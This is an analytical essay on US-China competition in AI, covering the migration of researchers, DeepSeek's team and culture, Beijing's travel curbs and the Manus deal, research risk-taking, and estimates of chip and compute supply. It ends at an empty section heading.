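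### What a list of authors leaves out

These samples are drawn from published papers, so they leave out an engineer who spent 2025 training an unreleased model at Anthropic and published nothing, but may well include a doctoral student listed sixth on one accepted paper. Ma and Yang acknowledge that their sample has too many academics and too few people from industry, though they think this doesn't change the direction of the results for the United States and China.

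Google employed more of these authors than any other institution in 2022, but Peking University and Tsinghua University now hold the first two places, followed by KAIST in South Korea. The shift to China could be smaller than it appears, because the leading American companies now publish less of their best work and Google's researchers may still work there.

Students also complicate the count. A doctoral student at Tsinghua has an affiliation in China even if she has already accepted a job in California. Digital Science, a data company, estimates that 47 percent of China's AI researchers are students, compared with about 30 percent in the West. It also counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese summary of an article by Ma in the *Washington Post*. The AI Index must be counting different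 people, because it puts the United States far ahead of every other country in researchers and developers.

Company staff lists would be better evidence, but there are few of them. *The Economist* found that 15 percent of the people OpenAI credited for GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university. The Paulson Institute, MacroPolo's parent, had found that 38 percent of top researchers at American organisations in 2022 were graduates of Chinese universities, KrASIA reports. OpenAI therefore seems to depend on Chinese graduates much less than the conference figures suggest. Meta seems to depend on them more, since a leaked list showed that half of the original members of its superintelligence laboratory came from China.

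### The people behind DeepSeek

A few dozen people can matter more than thousands of conference authors, and DeepSeek is the best-documented example. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution at Stanford traced the careers of everyone named on the company's main papers. Their first study, in April 2025, covered 223 researchers and five papers. Their June 2026 update, written with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, covered 356 researchers and seven papers. Only 31 people appear on all seven, a group Johnston and Zegart call the Key Team.

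Johnston and Zegart found affiliations for 271 of the 356 DeepSeek researchers. Of these, 145 (53.5 percent) had never had an affiliation outside China, a strikingly high share for one of the laboratories closest to the frontier. The other 126 had been affiliated with an institution outside China, and only ten of the 31 people on the Key Team were among the 145. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* goes further than these figures support when it describes DeepSeek's team as entirely educated in China and says that talent that never left the country is building China's best AI.

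Eighty of the researchers had been at an American institution. They average 4,108 citations each, more than any other group in the study, and most are now in China. Johnston and Zegart conclude that the United States has trouble keeping the people it trains. Their data can't really show that, because researchers on DeepSeek papers are more likely than others to have gone to China. Sheehan and Zhuang's 100 researchers are a smaller sample but a better test, and most of them stayed.

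What the Hoover data do show is that DeepSeek draws on both kinds of career. It could not have built its team from returnees alone, and its most cited people are disproportionately those who spent time in America. (Citations overstate how quickly the team has improved. The median researcher's total rose from 249 to 681 in a year, partly because so many people cited DeepSeek's own 2025 papers.)

### Moves in both directions

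Some of the ten who left in Sheehan and Zhuang's group are very influential. Two founded companies, two took senior jobs at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders is Yang Zhilin, who graduated from Tsinghua in 2015, wrote widely cited papers as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot in 2023. Migration rates would count him as only one person in 100, but Moonshot's Kimi models might not exist without him.

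Chinese companies have also recruited people from the leading American laboratories. Wu Yonghui left Google for ByteDance in early 2025 to lead basic research in its AI division. Tencent's Yao Shunyu came from OpenAI. Such people can compare work in the two countries from experience.

Other researchers have moved from China to the United States. Kaiming He, who helped invent ResNet in Beijing, is now a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a distinguished scientist at Google DeepMind. American laboratories benefit from such moves every year, but because a Tsinghua graduate joining Google attracts less news coverage than a Google researcher joining ByteDance, the benefit goes largely unnoticed.

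Another researcher named Yao Shunyu, a physicist by training, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025 after less than a year, and wrote that Anthropic's public statements about China were among his reasons. Because he remained in American AI, national statistics do not reflect his move.

### Pay, prospects and suspicion

Researchers give several reasons for returning to China or never leaving, and money is the most disputed. Ma told an interviewer that Chinese pay is now fairly close to Silicon Valley's, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026). But Skillen reports in *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* that Silicon Valley pay packages are often two or three times as large as those at China's big technology companies.

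Chinese companies now offer very high pay for top AI talent. ByteDance has offered its AI staff special stock options to stop them leaving, and one robotics start-up advertised a salary of $18 million for a chief scientist, according to Semafor. An ordinary engineer probably still earns much more in California than in China.

Ten years ago, a Chinese graduate who wanted to train the most advanced models had little choice but to go abroad. Now DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba offer that work at home and in Chinese. In America, many Chinese researchers complain of a "bamboo ceiling" that keeps them out of senior jobs. But academics who return to China often face more bureaucracy and political constraints, and lose some foreign collaborators.

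American policy has also pushed people away. From 2018, Chinese students faced long delays in renewing visas and talk of a complete ban. A 2020 order by President Trump, still in force, bars graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that the US government links to China's armed forces. Prosecutors charged Chinese researchers in well-publicised cases, many of which later collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 percent said they felt racially profiled by the US government. More recently, the Trump administration has proposed a fee of $103,265 for new H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire skilled foreigners.

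It is hard to say how much difference any of this has made. Ma and Yang think that better jobs in China and stricter American visa rules both led more graduates to stay, but their data can't separate the two effects. The newest measures may not show up in the data yet, since many researchers who published in 2025 chose where to study years ago. Ma argues that Washington should repeal the 2020 order because American progress depends so heavily on Chinese researchers. On the figures above, about two-thirds of the leading researchers in the United States took their first degree in another country, and American universities don't produce nearly enough graduates to replace them.

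### Beijing's travel limits and the Manus case

China has tried to attract foreign researchers with a new visa for scientists and generous grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). Few seem to have come, judging by the 97 percent figure. China has been much more forceful in trying to keep its own people.

In 2025 Chinese officials advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reports that by May 2026 some people at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval for any foreign trip. Officials choose them by their importance to the country, regardless of rank. In September the government extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some executives, according to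 The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). New rules that took effect on 15 September also let the authorities bar citizens from leaving if they consider them a danger to industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). These bans can last months or years. Nobody outside the government knows how many researchers the travel limits cover.

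Manus, an AI agent that can browse the web and write reports, made officials more worried about losing talent. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 it became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought it that December for more than $2 billion.

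For a Chinese founder, this looked like a way to join an American company without asking Beijing. Chinese authorities began investigating almost at once and barred two of the co-founders from leaving the country. In spring 2026 they ordered Meta to undo the purchase on national security grounds. By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems, and the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). In August, Manus announced that it was becoming independent again (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026).

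The order could return the company, but it could not take back everything its engineers had told Meta's engineers in the five or six months they worked together. It may work better as a warning to others. Moving a start-up's headquarters to Singapore evidently doesn't put its founders beyond Beijing's reach, especially if they visit China or have family there.

The travel limits could also backfire. A young researcher who expects to need permission to travel once she becomes important has a reason to leave before then, and one already abroad has a reason to stay. Researchers who can't attend foreign conferences or visit other laboratories also learn less from them. Beijing may accept these losses if its main worry is leaks, but they hurt the same companies that it wants to catch up with America.

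### What people carry that papers don't

Where researchers train and work matters for the Western lead only if they take something with them that others could not get by reading. The best evidence that they do comes from other sciences. Stanford SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* summarises a 2026 working paper by Shihang Ru and three colleagues on chemistry, physics and the life sciences. They used more than 600,000 papers in selective journals from 2003 to 2022 and identified nearly 10,000 scientists with Chinese names who had moved from a foreign institution to one in China.

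One analysis was limited to scientists in China who already had co-authors abroad, to separate the effect of working with a returnee from that of international contacts in general. A citation-based score for the quality of their research rose by about 8 percent in the year they first worked with a returnee and about 15 percent after three years. These scientists could already read foreign papers and work with foreigners, so the returnee must have added something else, perhaps specialised skills or a better sense of which problems were worth pursuing.

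The paper also links one more returnee at a typical institution to a 17 percent gain among local scientists who had worked with neither returnees nor foreigners. That seems too large an effect for one person to have. The comparison accounts for the institution's existing strength, but institutions that attract returnees may also be improving for other reasons. The gains were concentrated in chemistry and physics and were weak or absent in the life sciences, so applying the percentages to AI would be a mistake.

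Returnees might have a smaller effect in AI because papers, code and open weights spread a lot of knowledge without anyone moving. But the most valuable knowledge in closed laboratories is unpublished, including which expensive experiments failed and how to keep a huge training run from going wrong. A researcher who knows that an idea failed at OpenAI can save a Chinese laboratory months of work and a lot of scarce compute without copying any code.

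Chinese models are four to eight months behind, so the details of a particular American model may be of little use by the time someone who knows them has changed jobs and moved across the Pacific. Judgement about what to try next and experience of running a large team stay useful for longer. People like Wu and Yao are probably more valuable to their new employers for that judgement and experience than for any secret.

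Chinese laboratories can catch up without researchers moving between countries. DeepSeek worked out how to train a reasoning model without OpenAI's method, and more than half of the team members whose careers are known had never worked or studied abroad. If Beijing or Washington stopped all movement of researchers, Chinese laboratories would lose a source of help but keep most of their staff, while American laboratories would lose their main source of new researchers.

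The talent figures are much stronger evidence of a change in the supply of researchers than in who makes the important discoveries. A country can quadruple its number of conference authors without making a discovery as important as the Transformer, and American institutions still had the larger share of the papers that ICLR's reviewers chose for talks in 2026. But supply affects invention after a delay. China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, compared with 500,000 in the United States, and the students in Digital Science's count are years away from running their own projects. Most of the people leading laboratories in 2026 trained when the best Chinese graduates still went to America. The larger group that stayed in China will reach the same stage in the 2030s.

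## Research culture in Chinese and Western laboratories

More researchers won't produce original discoveries unless their employers let them try things that may fail. Demis Hassabis implied that Chinese laboratories don't allow this when he blamed "mindset" for the lack of a Chinese invention comparable to the transformer. People who run those laboratories have said similar things, but they also blame customers, a shortage of chips and a late start.

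The testable form of the claim is that Chinese laboratories choose problems someone has already shown to be solvable, and therefore don't open new directions. The usual explanations are that investors want quick returns, managers care about public rankings, large companies have product deadlines, and junior researchers defer to senior ones. These are features of organisations, and they vary within a country and can change in a few years. "Mindset" alone is too vague to test, because anyone who believes in it can treat each Chinese success as an exception.

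The strong form of the claim covers every Chinese laboratory, so a couple of clear counterexamples would refute it. A weaker form is that Chinese laboratories take fewer such risks than American ones would with the same chips and money. This could be true even if DeepSeek is very original, but it is much harder to check because the leading American laboratories have far more chips and money.

### Liang Wenfeng on imitation

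DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has criticised Chinese companies for imitation more bluntly than most foreigners have. He had given only two interviews before R1 made him famous, both to the Chinese outlet Waves, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. In the first, *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), he said his hedge fund had set up DeepSeek as a separate company with no direct connection to finance.

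People usually quote the second interview, from July 2024. In the translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang said people often put China one or two years behind, but "the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation". UTS's *What does the man behind DeepSeek want?* has almost the same wording, so the translation seems reliable. He thought China lacked confidence and the knowledge of how to organise talented people, but not money, since ByteDance and Tencent make large profits by world standards. When ChatGPT came out, he said, Chinese investors and big companies decided the gap was too large and turned to applications. He linked these habits to a particular phase of economic growth and expected original work to become more common.

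In the same interview, Liang blamed limited access to chips as well as a lack of confidence. He said money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but bans on shipping advanced chips were. He estimated that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. By his estimate, they needed twice as much because of weaker model design and training, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently.

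Liang's remarks from 2026 are harder to rely on. In late July, a transcript of a four-hour meeting with investors spread across the Chinese internet. Bloomberg, in a report carried by Fortune (2026), had not verified the transcript but said DeepSeek had paused a new funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments. The meeting therefore probably happened, and some of the transcript is probably accurate. Its questions about revenue and public shareholders fit a meeting with investors better than the session with staff described in *Despite China’s 996 culture, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don’t* (Royle, 2026).

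In the transcript, Liang says that DeepSeek's staff generally don't work overtime and have no performance targets, because people can't do research under too much pressure. He says assigned work should take no more than half their time, they can spend the rest as they like, and he turns down projects to protect that time. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that the company deliberately chose not to improve many of its products and at one point in 2025 considered closing its consumer products.

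In another passage, translated by Momentum Works, Liang says half of DeepSeek's core researchers are labelling data, meaning they prepare high-quality examples for training. American laboratories started this earlier and with more money, and he thinks Chinese ones have been doing it for only about half a year. If he is right, even the Chinese laboratory best known for its freedom has many of its most valuable people doing work that others have already shown to be useful. All of this is what a founder told people whose money he wanted, and his employees might describe the company differently.

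### The January 2026 meeting

On 10 January 2026, Tsinghua University and Z.ai hosted AGI-Next, the Beijing conference where Lin Junyang gave his odds of China overtaking America. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* translates about half of a 40-page Chinese transcript. The moderator asked each panellist how likely a Chinese company was to lead the world in AI in three to five years, and what would have to change first.

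Yao Shunyu of Tencent thought the probability was "actually quite high". Lin, of Alibaba's Qwen team, said 20 percent and called even that very optimistic. Tang Jie of Z.ai and Yang Qiang, a professor in Hong Kong, gave no number. Press reports made the panel sound gloomier than it was. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) attributed odds of less than 20 percent to researchers from Alibaba, Tencent and start-ups collectively, though it mentioned Yao's optimism further down.

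Yao's account is also the strongest evidence for the cultural claim, because he has worked at OpenAI. In China, he said, "people still prefer to work on safer problems". His example was pre-training, which is very hard, but Chinese teams are confident they can work it out within months because others have done it. They are less willing to take on long-term memory or continual learning (a model's ability to keep learning after its training ends), because nobody knows whether either can be done.

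He gave several reasons, including the business environment and an attachment to rankings. He also thought much of the difference might be a matter of time, because by his account OpenAI started on this work in 2022 and Chinese laboratories in 2023. He added that American laboratories may differ from one another more than they differ from Chinese ones, which makes it hard to use him as evidence of a national culture. eWeek quotes him as saying that a risk-taking spirit is "still missing", while in ChinaTalk's milder version China "may still lack" enough people willing to take very risky bets.

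Sources also differ on what Tang said about the gap. In ChinaTalk's translation, he says it "might still be widening", because American companies keep most of their models closed, and then that it hasn't narrowed as much as people in China imagined. AI Proem's *First week of Z.ai and MiniMax's IPOs* includes only a version of the milder point, that the gap may not have narrowed, though he probably said both. Tang disagreed that nobody in China takes risks, and named Lin, Yao and the people behind Kimi as examples of a younger generation that does. He thought they needed more time for original work and suggested that the government could help with that.

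Lin spoke mostly about compute. He thought American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much as Chinese ones, and that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of it into next-generation research. His team at Alibaba used most of its compute to meet delivery requirements. He added that Americans are naturally more willing to take risks, and that rich people in China would not have paid for early electric cars with leaking roofs. The remark about delivery describes what he saw every day at work, so it deserves more weight than the one about Americans, which generalises from an anecdote.

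### Who decides what researchers work on

Lin's talk shows how customers can set a laboratory's agenda. Phone makers found one Qwen model too large and another too small, so his team built one in between. Korean acquaintances complained that Qwen didn't work in Korean at all, and users in Pakistan asked for Urdu. Qwen3 eventually supported 119 languages and dialects. This work helped make Qwen popular around the world, but it left less compute for projects that no customer had asked for.

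He also said he regrets not pushing for Alibaba to design a chip and a model together. In 2021 the company's chip designers asked him whether AI models would still be transformers in three years, the time it takes to make a new chip. He told them he didn't even know whether he would still be at Alibaba. Models were still transformers three years later. Neither side understood the other's work well enough, an organisational failure that could happen in any large company.

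Small companies have even less room. A Z.ai employee told AI Proem that it is hard to think about grand strategy when the company is trying to survive. Tang similarly said at the conference that a failed project can set a developer back half a year. He took a large risk himself in 2019, when his Tsinghua laboratory paused its work in two other areas of AI where it was doing well internationally and turned to large models. Google and OpenAI had already begun that work, but it was far from obvious how important it would become.

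DeepSeek could be different because a hedge fund backed it and it took no outside money until 2026. In 2024 Liang said that anyone on the team could use the company's chips without asking for approval, and that most of his researchers were recent graduates or doctoral students. He hired them for curiosity and said that many had unusual backgrounds. He also said that nobody on the team behind the V2 model had returned from overseas. That can't be true of the whole company, given how many of its researchers had foreign affiliations in the Hoover study.

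DeepSeek publishes detailed technical reports as part of the same system. Liang told Waves that the company loses nothing by publishing and that researchers get a sense of achievement when others follow their work. He considered secrecy a temporary defence at best, and thought a team that had learned to innovate was harder to copy than any one method. Publication also rewards originality, because a researcher gains little reputation from a report that repeats someone else's method.

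Nathan Lambert visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in spring 2026 and found other differences. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, he reports that many core contributors are students, while OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer internships. Building a good model takes a lot of dull work on data and code, and he found Chinese researchers more willing to do it and less upset when a manager leaves their idea out of the model. This makes their laboratories excellent fast followers. Some of the leaders he met wanted more ambitious research but doubted it would come soon, because schools and employers would have to change what they reward.

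His impressions have limits, since people usually behave well in front of guests. An employee of one of the laboratories replied that rivalry between Chinese teams is real and that people may have hidden it from a visitor. The employee also doubted that strong engineering would be enough to build superintelligence, and complained that an engineering mentality and "power" often overwhelm broader thinking. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, by another member of the group, warns that everyone they met was trying to make a good impression.

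### Pressures in American laboratories

American researchers also have reasons to avoid risky work or to keep it to themselves. The leading companies publish much less than they used to, so a researcher with a new idea may get no public credit for it. Credit inside the company, and the very high pay that goes with it, then matter more. Lambert heard that some laboratories have had to pay off a top researcher to stop complaints about an idea left out of the final model. He also repeats a widespread rumour that Meta's Llama group collapsed because of internal politics. Both stories are rumours, but rewarding individual fame could plausibly cause such problems.

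Commercial pressure is strong too. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, on revenue of $4.5 billion. A company that loses money this fast has to keep producing models that customers will pay for. Hassabis had trouble with commercial pressure at Google. ChinaTalk compares him with Liang, drawing on Sebastian Mallaby's biography *The Infinity Machine*. Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google so that he could do research without spending his best years raising money, and later complained of being treated as just another employee. He left Google in August 2026 to work on drug discovery and the effects of AGI on society.

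Long hours are common in both China and the United States. Chinese technology companies are known for "996", a schedule of 9am to 9pm, six days a week, which has been illegal since 2021 but is still used. Royle reports that Silicon Valley companies are now adopting it and that some companies are considering contracts that require 72-hour weeks. If Liang is right that pressure spoils research, this schedule would make American laboratories less original.

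The leading American laboratories have investors who will pay for enormous experiments long before they bring in revenue. Belief in AGI helps, because someone who expects a general-purpose system within a few years can justify research that no current customer wants. DeepSeek has the same goal. Liang told Waves that his company's "destination is AGI" and that it therefore had to study new model designs, whereas a company that only wanted to build applications could reasonably use Llama's. Many Chinese companies did that in 2024, which supports the weaker version of the cultural claim, but most Western companies also built on methods that others had invented.

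### How much compute goes to experiments

A laboratory's spending can show its priorities better than its founder's speeches. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of their research and development compute OpenAI and two Chinese companies used for the final training of released models. The Chinese companies had to disclose their finances when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The last column of the table shows the rest of each company's research and development compute, calculated from the paper's figures.

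| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share for final training | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |
| MiniMax | Oct 2024 to Sept 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |

Final training takes up less than a quarter of research compute at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share is higher, but about 40 percent of its final training cost comes from a rough estimate for a single video model.

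These shares don't show what the experiments were for. "Everything else" includes generating training data and training models that the company never releases, and some experiments only reconstruct what a competitor has done. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few for firm conclusions. Still, the figures don't support the idea that Chinese laboratories skip experiments.

The difference in total spending is much larger than the difference in shares. Suppose a researcher proposes an experiment that would cost $20 million and will probably fail. It would take less than half a percent of OpenAI's budget for everything except final training, but more than a tenth of Z.ai's. A manager with the same attitude to risk could sensibly approve it at OpenAI and refuse it at Z.ai. An outsider who saw only the two decisions might conclude that the Chinese manager was more timid.

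### Two counterexamples

DeepSeek's latent attention is hard to reconcile with the strong claim. According to Liang, a young researcher was summarising how attention designs had developed and decided to try an alternative. The company then formed a team, which spent months getting it to work. Another AI researcher told Waves that most companies would have stopped such an idea at the start, because hardly anyone had successfully changed attention since its invention. DeepSeek could not be sure that the new design would work in a large model.

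Moonshot took a similar risk when it trained Kimi K2 with the Muon optimizer instead of the standard one. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, told the January conference that Muon doubled what the model learned from each token, but that training became unstable and his team had to devise a fix.

Both companies took technical risks to reach goals that American laboratories had mostly set, so the counterexamples don't refute the weaker claim. Two companies also can't represent dozens of Chinese developers. In the leaked transcript, Liang himself complains that China has far too many foundation model developers and that they all do the same thing.

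In an interview translated by Georgetown University's CSET, the neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo agreed that R1 was not a breakthrough "from 0 to 1" like the transformer. He called it development "from 1 to 100", which he thought might have the larger effect. He may be right about the economy, but a country that only develops others' inventions still has to wait for them.

### Telling culture from compute

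Comparing Chinese companies helps separate the effects of culture from those of the chip shortage. The large internet companies have more money than DeepSeek and, according to the leaked transcript, got more of Huawei's newest chips. Yet the researchers Lambert met feared ByteDance as a competitor and admired DeepSeek for its research. ByteDance keeps its best models closed, so it may have good ideas that outsiders haven't seen. But the comparison suggests that how a company organises research matters as well as how many chips it has.

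DeepSeek's success is less clear evidence for the value of research freedom when the company is compared with other Chinese start-ups. Waves described it as the only company outside the technology giants with 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, so either its freedom or its chips could explain its success.

If Western laboratories with little compute also stick to proven methods, the caution of Chinese laboratories has little to do with China. Mistral's use of latent attention would fit that explanation, but a proper test would need data on how risky the projects were at many such laboratories, which nobody seems to have collected.

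Small-scale research helps separate the effects of culture from those of chip shortages because it depends less on chips. Liang says in the transcript that exploratory work needs ideas and very few chips, and compares it to a lucky dip open to anyone. Hassabis thinks a new idea needs testing at a reasonable scale. They may be describing different stages, since one person thought of latent attention but a team had to make it work. If Liang is right about the first stage, Chinese laboratories short of chips should still produce plenty of original small-scale work, and a lack of it would point to incentives or habits. University research is the closest thing to a test of this. At ICLR, China has a smaller share of talks than of ordinary papers, which slightly favours the cultural explanation.

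The cultural explanation may weaken with time. Wang Qian, who founded a Chinese AI company, recalled in Geopolitechs' *A CCTV conversation* that two or three years earlier people kept asking whether such work belonged in the United States, and said those doubts had largely gone. Wang was speaking on state television, where optimism is expected. But if a lack of confidence held Chinese laboratories back in 2023, as Liang thought, that can change much faster than a deep-rooted culture could.

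Continual learning, Yao's example of a problem that people in China avoid, is now a good test. At the same conference, Tang listed it among his aims for 2026. In the leaked transcript, Liang treats it as the main obstacle to AGI, but admits that few people at DeepSeek work on it and that none of their ideas has worked yet. He says nobody else has a working method either. If a Chinese laboratory publishes the first method that competitors adopt, even the weaker claim will be hard to defend. If an American laboratory does so first, a method that took billions of dollars' worth of experiments would fit the compute explanation, while one that a few people found on a small cluster would suggest that Chinese laboratories could have found it too.

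## Whether compute and automated research make a short lead last

A leading AI laboratory uses most of its research compute on experiments. Denain and Wu estimate that less than a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into the final training of released models. Many ideas fail, and researchers have to test the promising ones together and at several model sizes before using them in an expensive training run. If discoveries depend on experiments that need chips, a country with fewer chips should make fewer discoveries, however good its researchers are.

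If one idea in 20 proves useful, a laboratory with enough compute to run serious tests of 160 ideas a year will find about eight useful ones. A rival with a sixteenth of the compute can test ten ideas and has a 60 percent chance of finding no useful ones. The real difference is probably smaller, because both laboratories would test their most promising ideas first and the rival can use any discovery that becomes public.

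Small tests can also mislead. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers. A mixture-of-experts design might make training only 1.1 times as efficient in a small run of 10²⁰ operations, but four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A laboratory that could do only the small run might reasonably drop the idea. Some of the best ideas will look like failures on a small cluster, even if Liang Wenfeng is right that thinking of something new takes very few chips.

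### How many chips each country has

Analysts count AI compute in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's peak speed with that of the H100, a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up every route by which Chinese companies had obtained chips, mostly up to the end of 2025:

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
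| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The world total was about 20 million, so Chinese companies had access to roughly a seventh of it. ChinaTalk's other estimate, based on the needs of Chinese models, was nearly the same. But the largest item, rented chips, is one of the least certain. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is higher, at 660,000.

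Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which counts chips by location, finds that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, a ratio of seven to one. The gap between the leading laboratories is wider. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese ones rent abroad. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives 16 to 1 as the ratio between the two countries, more than double Epoch's figure.

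Revenue will probably help preserve the difference. Epoch found that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Chinese companies are also short of chips to serve the customers they already have. Tom's Hardware reported that, after launching Kimi K3, Moonshot suspended new subscriptions to keep enough compute for existing members.

### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

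China could escape the shortage by making its own chips, and Huawei is its largest maker. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million. That puts Huawei at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output, or 6 percent at the end of Epoch's range most favorable to Huawei. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100.

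For now the main limit is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. Chinese companies bought millions of foreign stacks before US controls on them took effect, and Epoch expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year, only about 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Half use a slower kind of memory, which makes them less suitable for some work.

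Epoch's projections to the end of the decade look like this:

| Year | Assumption about Huawei's memory supply | Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | All sources, including smuggling and stockpiles | Under 4% |
| 2028 | Chinese-made only | About 1% |
| 2028 | Ten times as much again through smuggling | About 11% |
| 2030 | A very optimistic expansion of Chinese memory | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

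The figure for 2028 is low because Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's. It doesn't mean that Huawei will make fewer chips, since Chinese memory production should grow quickly. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, fits about twice as many transistors into a given area as Huawei's Chinese manufacturer can. Huawei wants to make up for this by stacking layers of circuits. Its first AI chip of that kind is due in 2030, and in 2031 it hopes to match the transistor density of a much more advanced process. Nvidia expects to stack circuits in 2028, using denser layers.

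These projections depend on roadmaps that both companies could miss, and peak speed is only one measure. Measured by how fast chips move data, which is often the bottleneck in running a finished model, Huawei's 2028 output would be 3.2 percent of Nvidia's. Huawei can partly make up for its weaker chips by connecting thousands of them into one system, but its software uses the hardware less efficiently than Nvidia's does. According to Epoch, Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train a model on Ascend chips, but DeepSeek still had to go back to Nvidia. More recently, the delivery company Meituan said it had trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. If the claim is true, Chinese companies can now train large models on domestic hardware, though still with far fewer chips than the American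 leaders have.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, published on 6 November 2026, estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents of compute, up from 19,000 in June 2025, and projects 141,000 for early 2028. These figures are based on satellite pictures, cooling equipment and company statements. The site currently has 7 percent of the compute of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which Epoch calls the world's largest by that measure.

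Horinger uses 170 megawatts for its computers, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. Horinger has 18 percent of Colossus 2's power but only 7 percent of its compute, so it needs about two and a half times as much electricity per unit of compute. China can probably supply that electricity, given how fast it adds power stations, but it has more trouble filling data centres with chips. Z.ai's one-gigawatt data centre for Chinese chips has more power than Colossus 2, but Tom's Hardware points out that China can put up such a building much faster than it can make the chips.

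### Chips bought and rented from abroad

Foreign chips could increase China's compute faster than Huawei can. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. An H200 is about as fast as an H100 at arithmetic, so three million of them would double the Chinese total in ChinaTalk's count. President Trump has been open to selling them, but Beijing has avoided them to help its own chipmakers, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

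Chinese companies have relied more on renting chips. For years they could legally use advanced chips in foreign data centres, especially in Southeast Asia. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. By ChinaTalk's count, rented chips provided more than a third of the compute available to those companies.

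Chinese companies seem able to use data centers outside China for large training runs, and Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models in them already. ChinaTalk doubted that these data centers would be much use for this because they are far from China. That seems wrong, because the chips in one training run have to be close to each other but the engineers can be anywhere.

Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. A company's newest major model is three months old on average if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every year. Moonshot would therefore fall about three months further behind on average, even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. China's overall lag would grow by less if other Chinese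 companies released their models in between.

The rule may not hold. NDTV notes that Washington needs the help of Southeast Asian governments that Trump antagonised with tariffs, and Beijing can retaliate by restricting rare earth exports. Kyle Chan also pointed out that American data centres need many components from China.

### Kaplan's account of where progress came from

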